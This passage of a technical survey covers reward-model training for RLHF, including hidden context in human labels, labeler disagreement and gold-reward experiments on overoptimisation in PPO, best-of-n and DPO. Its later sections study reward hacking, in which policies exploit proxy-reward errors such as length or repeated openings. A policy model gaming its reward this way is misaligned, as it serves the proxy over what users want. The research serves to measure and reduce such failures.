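Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of such correlations on UltraFeedback. They generated labels from a known reward, with a quarter of its weight on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, and varied the correlation between these two features in the training data. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3 per cent with no correlation to 67.6 per cent with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the features were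 negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would have missed most of that fall. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that reward models also lose much of their accuracy on creative writing when the answers no longer differ in grammar, factual accuracy and length.

Confounding arises when the people who judge the answers also write the prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialist questions than other users do and are also more likely to prefer technical answers. Suppose doctors ask 90 per cent of the specialist questions, and 80 per cent of doctors but only 20 per cent of other people prefer a technical answer. Technical answers then win 74 per cent of the comparisons on specialist questions. A reward model given only the text will score technical answers higher on these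 questions, even when a patient is asking. If developers instead assigned prompts to labelers at random, and a tenth of the labelers were doctors, technical answers would win only 26 per cent of the time. Random assignment removes the confounding, but the result is still an average over two groups with different preferences.

The pair also ran an experiment on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Each objective has its own type of prompt. They used a version of the dataset with synthetic labels for the missing combinations to train three kinds of reward model, and gave each the objective as an input. When objective and prompt type always matched in training, all three models scored just under 55 per cent on response pairs where they did not match, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training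 data included more mismatched cases. Real datasets often do not record the user's objective, which makes the task harder.

### When readers want different things

Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer plain prose and 40 per cent prefer ornate prose, and that two answers differ in no other way. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices with a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, in favour of plain prose. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of writing plainly are

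$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ln 1.5}{0.1}\Big) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58,$$

so it writes plainly about 98 per cent of the time. The reward model has fitted the choices exactly, and the optimisation does the rest. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy would write plainly 60 per cent of the time, as often as readers choose plain prose. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even a 51:49 split among readers becomes roughly 60:40 in the policy's output.

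Always writing plainly can be defended when the policy has no information about its reader, because it suits 60 per cent of people, while matching the 60:40 split at random suits only 52 per cent. But the same 40 per cent of readers always get prose they like less, and the policy could serve them if it could identify them. A request for ornate prose in the prompt would be enough, provided the reward model had learned to score responses to such requests correctly.

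The same choices could also come from readers who all waver, each picking plain prose six times in ten, in which case there would be no minority to serve. One label per person isn't enough to distinguish the two situations, but people could be asked to judge the same pair again on another day. Readers with fixed tastes would repeat their choice, while those who waver would repeat it only about half the time.

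### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as a reader's taste or the instructions a labeler followed. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly selected pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

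Under this rule, the ranking of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose the example also includes a clumsy ornate answer. The 60 per cent who like plain prose rank the plain answer first, the good ornate one second and the clumsy ornate one third. The other 40 per cent rank the good ornate answer first, the clumsy ornate one second and the plain one third.

| Answer | Wins against plain | Wins against good ornate | Wins against clumsy ornate | Average |
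|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Good ornate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy ornate | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Readers still prefer the plain answer to each rival, but the good ornate answer has the highest average win rate. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, its fitted score is about 0.3 above that of the plain answer. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimal policy now writes the good ornate answer about 95 per cent of the time. A developer could cause this reversal without any change in readers' tastes, by collecting comparisons from a model that sometimes writes bad ornate prose.

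Borda count also gives labelers an incentive to misreport their preferences. If everyone who likes plain prose claimed to prefer the clumsy ornate answer to the good one, the good answer's average would fall to 40 per cent and plain prose would win.

Comparisons can also hide how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but may determine whether a poorer student can afford college. Because each comparison records only which answer a person prefers, the reward model learns to score the information low, although its average benefit is high. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can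 always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving strong preferences more weight could be dangerous if it meant catering to people with the most extreme views.

Even with averaging, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average score are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Random slips of judgement may meet this condition, but a taste for ornate prose does not, because a reader with that taste rates every ornate answer higher than the average person does.

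Hidden context can have a measurable effect on the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a mean and a variance for each response's score, and calculated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. On HH-RLHF, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% when they combined the two without recording which objective applied.

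### How much labelers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several labelers judged each pair. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that labelers made opposing choices on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They then classified the causes of disagreement in 50 sampled pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

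| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small and the researchers had to infer people's reasons, but style clearly accounts for much of the disagreement. Reward models did not reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' score gaps on disputed pairs resembled those on pairs where labelers agreed, even when the models trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice. The 60:40 calculation may therefore be optimistic, since it assumes the reward model learns the small gap correctly.

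Agreement on stories varies widely between studies, so agreement on one set of stories is a poor guide to agreement on another. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), labelers agreed on barely more than half of the comparisons, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.07. One labeler favoured stories by reasoning models 70 to 80 per cent of the time on most criteria, while another chose them overall in only 37 per cent of cases. Each labeler's overall choices tracked some criteria more closely than others, which suggests that people weighed the same qualities differently. Expert judges in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), however, agreed on 77 to 85 per cent of story comparisons. They were comparing a specially trained model with its baseline, so the differences may have been easier to see.

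Some disagreement is plain error. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found that an older reward model scored the rejected response higher on 26 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs. A separate language model agreed with the human labels on 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on that dataset, but on only 34 per cent of those it misranked both times. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore come from ambiguous or mistaken labels.

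Conflicting labels can also lead a reward model to rely on superficial features. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on curated preference data, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to produce models that used spurious features such as text format.

### Limited attention

A labeler may also miss a difference that would matter on a careful reading. Xing models this by setting the log-odds of a choice to $d + a\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a careful reader would see, $a$ is the attention the labeler gives it, and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a preference for a familiar format. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few labelers notice.

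Suppose the kinder of the two letters about the missed wedding is two points better, but hurried labelers have an attention of 0.1. They will choose it 55 per cent of the time, the same rate as fully attentive labelers if it were 0.2 points better. With the actual two-point difference, a majority vote of three fully attentive labelers would identify the better letter about 96 per cent of the time. By Xing's lower bound, reaching 95 per cent reliability with hurried labelers requires at least 81 labels. Even then, we could not tell from the labels whether the difference was small or just hard to see.

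Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, everyone shares the same values, and answer A is better than B, which is better than C. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but the differences between A and the other two are not. At one signal strength, labelers choose A over B and A over C 60 per cent of the time, and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks B above A. These percentages are close to those for plain and ornate prose, where the cause was a split in taste. A developer with only these data could not tell whether to serve two groups of readers or give labelers more time.

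No single score per answer can reproduce such percentages exactly. Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The votes were inconsistent with any single score per model ($p = 0.008$), but the misfit was tiny, and counting ties as half wins weakened the result to $p = 0.06$. One score therefore describes a model's average standing quite well, but this is weak evidence about individual answers because the votes average over many prompts and users.

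*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly labelers hold their choices. Fifty participants compared chatbot responses and then explained their decisions, but in 200 cases the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to report the switch in 91 per cent of these cases. Their failure to report it does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, and some explanations still described the response they had originally chosen. But the same participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of these preferences are weak or vary between people.

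Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels did far more damage when the reversals fell on the closest pairs than on the clearest ones. The models also relied more on length as more labels were reversed at random. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of reversals rose to half, which leaves no information in the labels.

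Labelers' inattention may affect more than judgments of style. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the errors had been random and balanced, removing these labelers should have changed fewer verdicts.

### What more data can fix

Larger datasets solve the part of these problems that comes from random noise. With 100 independent labels on the plain and ornate answers, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 60 per cent figure is about ten percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about one. More data also help when informative comparisons are rare but present, such as those where a short answer is better than a long one. The poor accuracy that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured under strong correlations was partly due to this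 rarity, since perfect correlation is unrealistic and enough data could in principle separate the features.

Collecting more of the same data does not recover a variable that nobody recorded. With ten thousand anonymous labels, we can estimate more precisely the 60 per cent share of readers who prefer plain prose, but we still cannot identify those readers. As the estimate converges to 60 per cent, the optimal policy at a $\beta$ of 0.1 approaches writing plainly 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, if doctors keep asking most of the specialist questions, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same confounded preference.

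These problems call for different data. Developers can write pairs that differ in only one feature, assign prompts to labelers at random, and ask the same person to judge a pair twice. They can also record who made each choice, how long it took and why. With information about individual users, a reward model can fit more than one taste. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personalised method that aims to do this. But when a single answer has to serve two readers, someone must still decide how to weigh one reader's strong preference against the other's mild one.

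## Experiments with a known true reward

Researchers need to know the true reward at many points during training to see a policy overoptimise. Human labels are too expensive for this, because the differences are small and each point needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold reward model can score any response cheaply, so researchers can measure the gap between proxy and true reward. Many later studies of overoptimisation use the same design.

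### The original experiment

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues used a starting policy to generate pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts. They labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

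Some runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary output, with a KL divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0 for a single response, about 1.4 for 10 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

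One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

| Responses drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

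Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, but the average over many prompts rose smoothly to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### Where the curves peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

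$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The coefficients are fitted to the measurements. $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are unrelated to $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. With a larger $\alpha$, the true reward rises faster at first, and with a larger $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ or $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, it starts to decline earlier. The researchers chose the formulas by trying several on their data, without deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

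The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}d$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}.$$

A caption in the paper gives the first expression as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.

With illustrative coefficients of 1 and 0.3, the gold score peaks at a $d$ of 1.67, or a KL divergence of about 2.8, reached by drawing about 43 responses. The peak is 0.83 above the starting policy's score. Drawing more responses lowers the average gold score of the selected answer, but it doesn't fall back to the starting policy's until about 180,000 responses.

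For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\Big), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*.$$

With the same illustrative coefficients, the peak is now at a KL divergence of about 106. Because the ratio of the coefficients is in an exponent, a slightly better proxy moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. Lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.30 to 0.27 roughly doubles the KL divergence at the peak, to 223, and raises the maximum gold score by 30 per cent.

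Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses. When they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared gold scores at equal proxy scores, though PPO reached a higher peak.

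### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell as the proxies grew. Under the formula above, a larger proxy therefore helps mainly by letting the policy train for longer before the gold score starts to fall.

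More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the average test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and left the gold score unchanged. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

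The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covered only two policy sizes.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and KL divergence. Policies trained with different penalties followed the same gold curve, and a stronger penalty made them settle at an earlier point on it. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, widening the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

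### What the gold model cannot stand in for

The gold reward never changes in this design, so a falling gold score means the policy has become worse by the standard that produced the labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a policy can learn its reward model's errors, but much weaker evidence about how soon this would happen with human labelers.

The labels contained no noise, whereas *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites reports that more than 25 per cent of the labels in popular datasets such as HH-RLHF are noisy.

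The gold model and the proxies also belonged to the same GPT-3 family, and may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers appears to improve. The gold score can differ from human judgement, as in the riddle, where it puts the pothole slightly above the usual answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want.

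The experiment also doesn't isolate style. The gold score is a single number averaged over many kinds of request, so a decline could come from wrong facts, an irritating tone or both. The researchers do mention that in other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### Newer models and noisier labels

Three later studies repeat parts of the experiment with newer models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) retrained the reward model between rounds of PPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect of the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the design to creative writing.

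| Study | Gold reward model | Proxies | Comparisons | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, InstructGPT | 3M to 3B | 100,000 | PPO, best-of-n |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B, AlpacaFarm | 70M and 160M | 1,000 per round | PPO, four rounds |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama-based | 0.6B to 4B | 600 to 300,000 | Best-of-n, reweighted samples |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B, Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | About 22,000 | Online DPO |

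None of the three trained a policy with GRPO or asked people to rate the results. Raychev and colleagues used GRPO only to train some of their reward models.

The true reward again rose and then fell under PPO. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold score dropped below zero after the KL divergence passed about 200. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that an ordinary PPO policy had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158 in what the paper calls human evaluation, although the proxy reward rose throughout.

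A decline is still not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Some of Raychev and colleagues' runs had their highest gold rating at the last measurement. They might have declined with more training, but the experiment doesn't show that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a decline "a structural guarantee" when training maximises a simplified objective, which goes further than the evidence.

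The benefit of more data also held up, and Aouad and colleagues fitted a formula to it. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and found the highest average gold score that each proxy could achieve through best-of-n. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. If the pattern continues, going from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion comparisons would bring the same improvement as going from 600 to 300,000. The fit was close across the whole range, so a sharp threshold near 2,000 comparisons is unlikely. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

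Their theoretical model suggests why returns diminish. It treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, then

$$\text{average gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, the data cannot support a better choice than the best of those. The KL divergence $K$ from the starting policy sets a similar limit, because a policy at divergence $K$ can select roughly as strongly as someone choosing from $e^K$ responses. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of usable comparisons, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise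 the overall limit.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. It implies that a label gives no information about similar responses outside the dataset, but reward models are useful because they generalise to such responses. The experimental fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than the proof is.

Aouad and colleagues then added noise by drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The same formula still fitted well for both proxy sizes they tested. The growth pattern can hold despite noise even if the gold score at each amount of data is lower. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* did find lower gold scores for every algorithm it tested after adding 15 per cent label noise. Both experiments used artificial noise, and neither tested consistent errors such as mistaking length for quality.

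### Retraining between rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains $(d/k)\big(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log(d/k)\big)$, and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) \;+\; \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k.$$

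The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues obtained gold labels for 1,000 pairs of new responses from the latest policy. Later rounds gave higher gold scores and avoided the collapse seen in the first, but for most methods the improvement shrank after the third. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. That partly reflects the larger dataset, but reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so fresh data helped even without a larger dataset.

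The best runs restarted from the original supervised model every round. When training continued from the latest policy, with reward model data sampled from all rounds, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those policies had already overoptimised in earlier rounds and their outputs had become less varied, so the new reward model had less to learn from. Retraining the reward model seems to help most before a policy is far past its peak gold score.

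### Creative writing

Raychev and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating style, because all its prompts ask for stories. They trained their gold model on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. The proxies were generative reward models that compared two stories and named the better one. Some were trained with supervised learning and gave only a verdict, while others were trained with GRPO and wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers compared the policies trained against these proxies by Elo rating, which is based on how often a policy beats the others, with the gold model as judge.

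Larger reward models helped here too, even when they were larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters did best when trained with the largest verdict-only model, which had 14 billion. The pattern was less regular for reasoning models, and one with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 14 billion.

Raychev and colleagues did not clearly reproduce Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size. When a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters provided the reward, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the run. With verdict-only reward models, however, larger policies achieved higher gold ratings. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy moved less per step, so if anything it peaked later. The two experiments can't be compared directly, because Raychev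 and colleagues measured the peaks in steps and lacked reliable KL records.

They also varied the strength of the KL constraint in online DPO. The weakest constraint they tried ($\beta = 0.002$) gave the highest gold rating, and the strongest ($\beta = 0.1$) gave a much lower one. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since a strong constraint would hold a policy back while its true reward is still rising.

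Accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted which reward model would train the best policy. At every size, reasoning models agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than verdict-only models did, yet verdict-only models produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning models also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only models. In a separate test, a reasoning model produced a better policy after 250 steps of training, when its accuracy was 79.2 per cent, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3 per cent.

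The gold model gives only a verdict and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the proxies, so it may favour policies trained by similar models. Raychev and colleagues checked 80 pairs of stories with a much larger Qwen3 model. It chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to show a preference.

A policy could also get a high gold rating while its stories lost variety. In one setting, when a policy trained by a verdict-only model reached its highest gold rating, 94 per cent of its stories began with the same line.

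## Experiments comparing on-policy and offline training

Training offline, for example with standard DPO, does not free a policy from dependence on a reward model. In most direct comparisons, offline training produces a worse policy than on-policy training, and it also overoptimises.

### The same loss with different samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches using the same loss for both. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's:

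$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows. Tang and colleagues used a related loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation), which penalises the squared distance between $h$ and a fixed target. Either loss works on pairs from any source. Their offline runs used pairs from a fixed dataset. In their online runs, the current policy generated both responses and a proxy preference model labelled which was preferred. A preference model serves the same purpose as a reward model but takes both responses as input together.

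The rest of the design follows Gao and colleagues. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabeled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline policy learned directly from these labels, and the online policy learned from a proxy trained on the same labels. Policies and proxies had 770 million parameters. The gold model then judged how often each policy beat a strong fixed opponent.

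Both kinds of policy improved and then declined as the KL divergence grew. At a given divergence the online policies generally did better, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The online policies did better even though the offline runs included a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting that earlier work had tuned for summarisation. The comparison does not account for compute. Online training uses more of it because the policy has to generate text and a model has to score it.

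### Explanations that failed

It is not obvious why online training should win, since both policies ultimately learn from the same labels. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations.

To check whether online training helps simply because it provides more varied responses, the team saved every pair from an online run and used them for offline training in random order. Using the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run step by step. The policy trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The policy therefore seems to benefit from pairs that resemble what it currently writes, even if a slightly older version wrote them.

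Another possibility was that the responses in the offline data were too poor. The team replaced them with responses from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and used the gold model to label the new pairs. The offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, even though those responses were worse.

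The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, but it did not close. On two of the three tasks tested, larger policies also got closer to online performance when they trained on the shuffled online data, so variety in the data may matter more for large models than the main experiment suggests. Variety also explained more of the gap when the team replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair. The online advantage then disappeared on the Chatbot Arena data but remained elsewhere, and training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

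A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also be used to compare two responses, because the sign of $h$ shows which one it ranks higher. Offline policies agreed with the gold model on 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs, while online policies did no better than chance. The online policies still generated better responses, and among offline policies, ranking pairs more accurately was not associated with generating better responses.

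The loss helps explain this. Suppose training halves the probability of the winning response and cuts that of the losing response to a tenth. Then $h$ is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, so the loss has improved even though both responses are now less likely. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the dataset became less likely in every kind of training, most of all offline. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which offline training never evaluates.

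### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether purely offline training overoptimises. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three offline losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

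For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The team saw similar trends with a Gemma model and on HH-RLHF.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of gold score, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as their formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the same rise and fall, but it does little to show which equation is right. GPT-4's judgement may also differ from that of human readers.

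Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how little a finite dataset constrains the policy. Suppose there are three possible replies to a prompt, and the starting model is equally likely to write each. Two labelers disagree about the first two replies, and the third is not in the data. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy is equally likely to write the first two. A policy that writes each of them 50 per cent of the time has the same loss as one that writes each of them 1 per cent of the time and the third reply 98 per cent of the time, even if the third reply is nonsense.

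An on-policy method would soon sample the third reply and have the reward model score it, so the reply's probability would depend on that score, even if the score was wrong. In a small artificial language with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

Offline policies also learn spurious features. Implicit reward depended much more on length in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger models, and a tighter KL constraint increased this dependence at every size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity or little room to change relies on the simplest features. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation.

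### Rare responses in the data

Offline training can also misjudge responses that appear too rarely in the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two forms of this problem. In Type I reward hacking, a few lucky comparisons make a poor response look better than it is, and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a good response looks worse than it is, and the policy stops writing it.

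Suppose a dataset has many comparisons among good answers but only one that includes a bad answer, whose reward is one point lower than the other answer's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bad answer has a 27 per cent chance of being preferred. If it is, the DPO loss keeps falling as the bad answer becomes more likely relative to the other one, and no other comparison counteracts this.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a choice among three responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. For datasets of any size, there are cases where DPO, IPO and a related method, SimPO, have at least a $1/(e(1+e))$ chance, or about 10 per cent, of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy. In the corresponding result for Type II, the starting model is already the best available, and training makes it more than 0.1 worse with at least the same probability.

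Staying close to the starting model does not prevent either problem, because that model may often write responses that the dataset barely covers. Type II could affect a concise, witty reply if the dataset consists mostly of long, earnest ones. The proofs assume that the three responses are unrelated, but a language model can learn about a rare response from similar ones.

The same unlucky comparison could also mislead a separate reward model. Sampling the bad answer again during on-policy training would not correct its score unless someone also judged it again. Offline methods can reduce some of the damage. Rashidinejad and Tian propose one that learns less from untrustworthy comparisons, and report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses.

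Offline data may also contain a reward model's errors, because developers often use models to label it. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), a language model with as few as 125 million parameters learns from some human comparisons and then labels other pairs for offline training of a larger model. The smaller model outputs a single number and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it is effectively a reward model.

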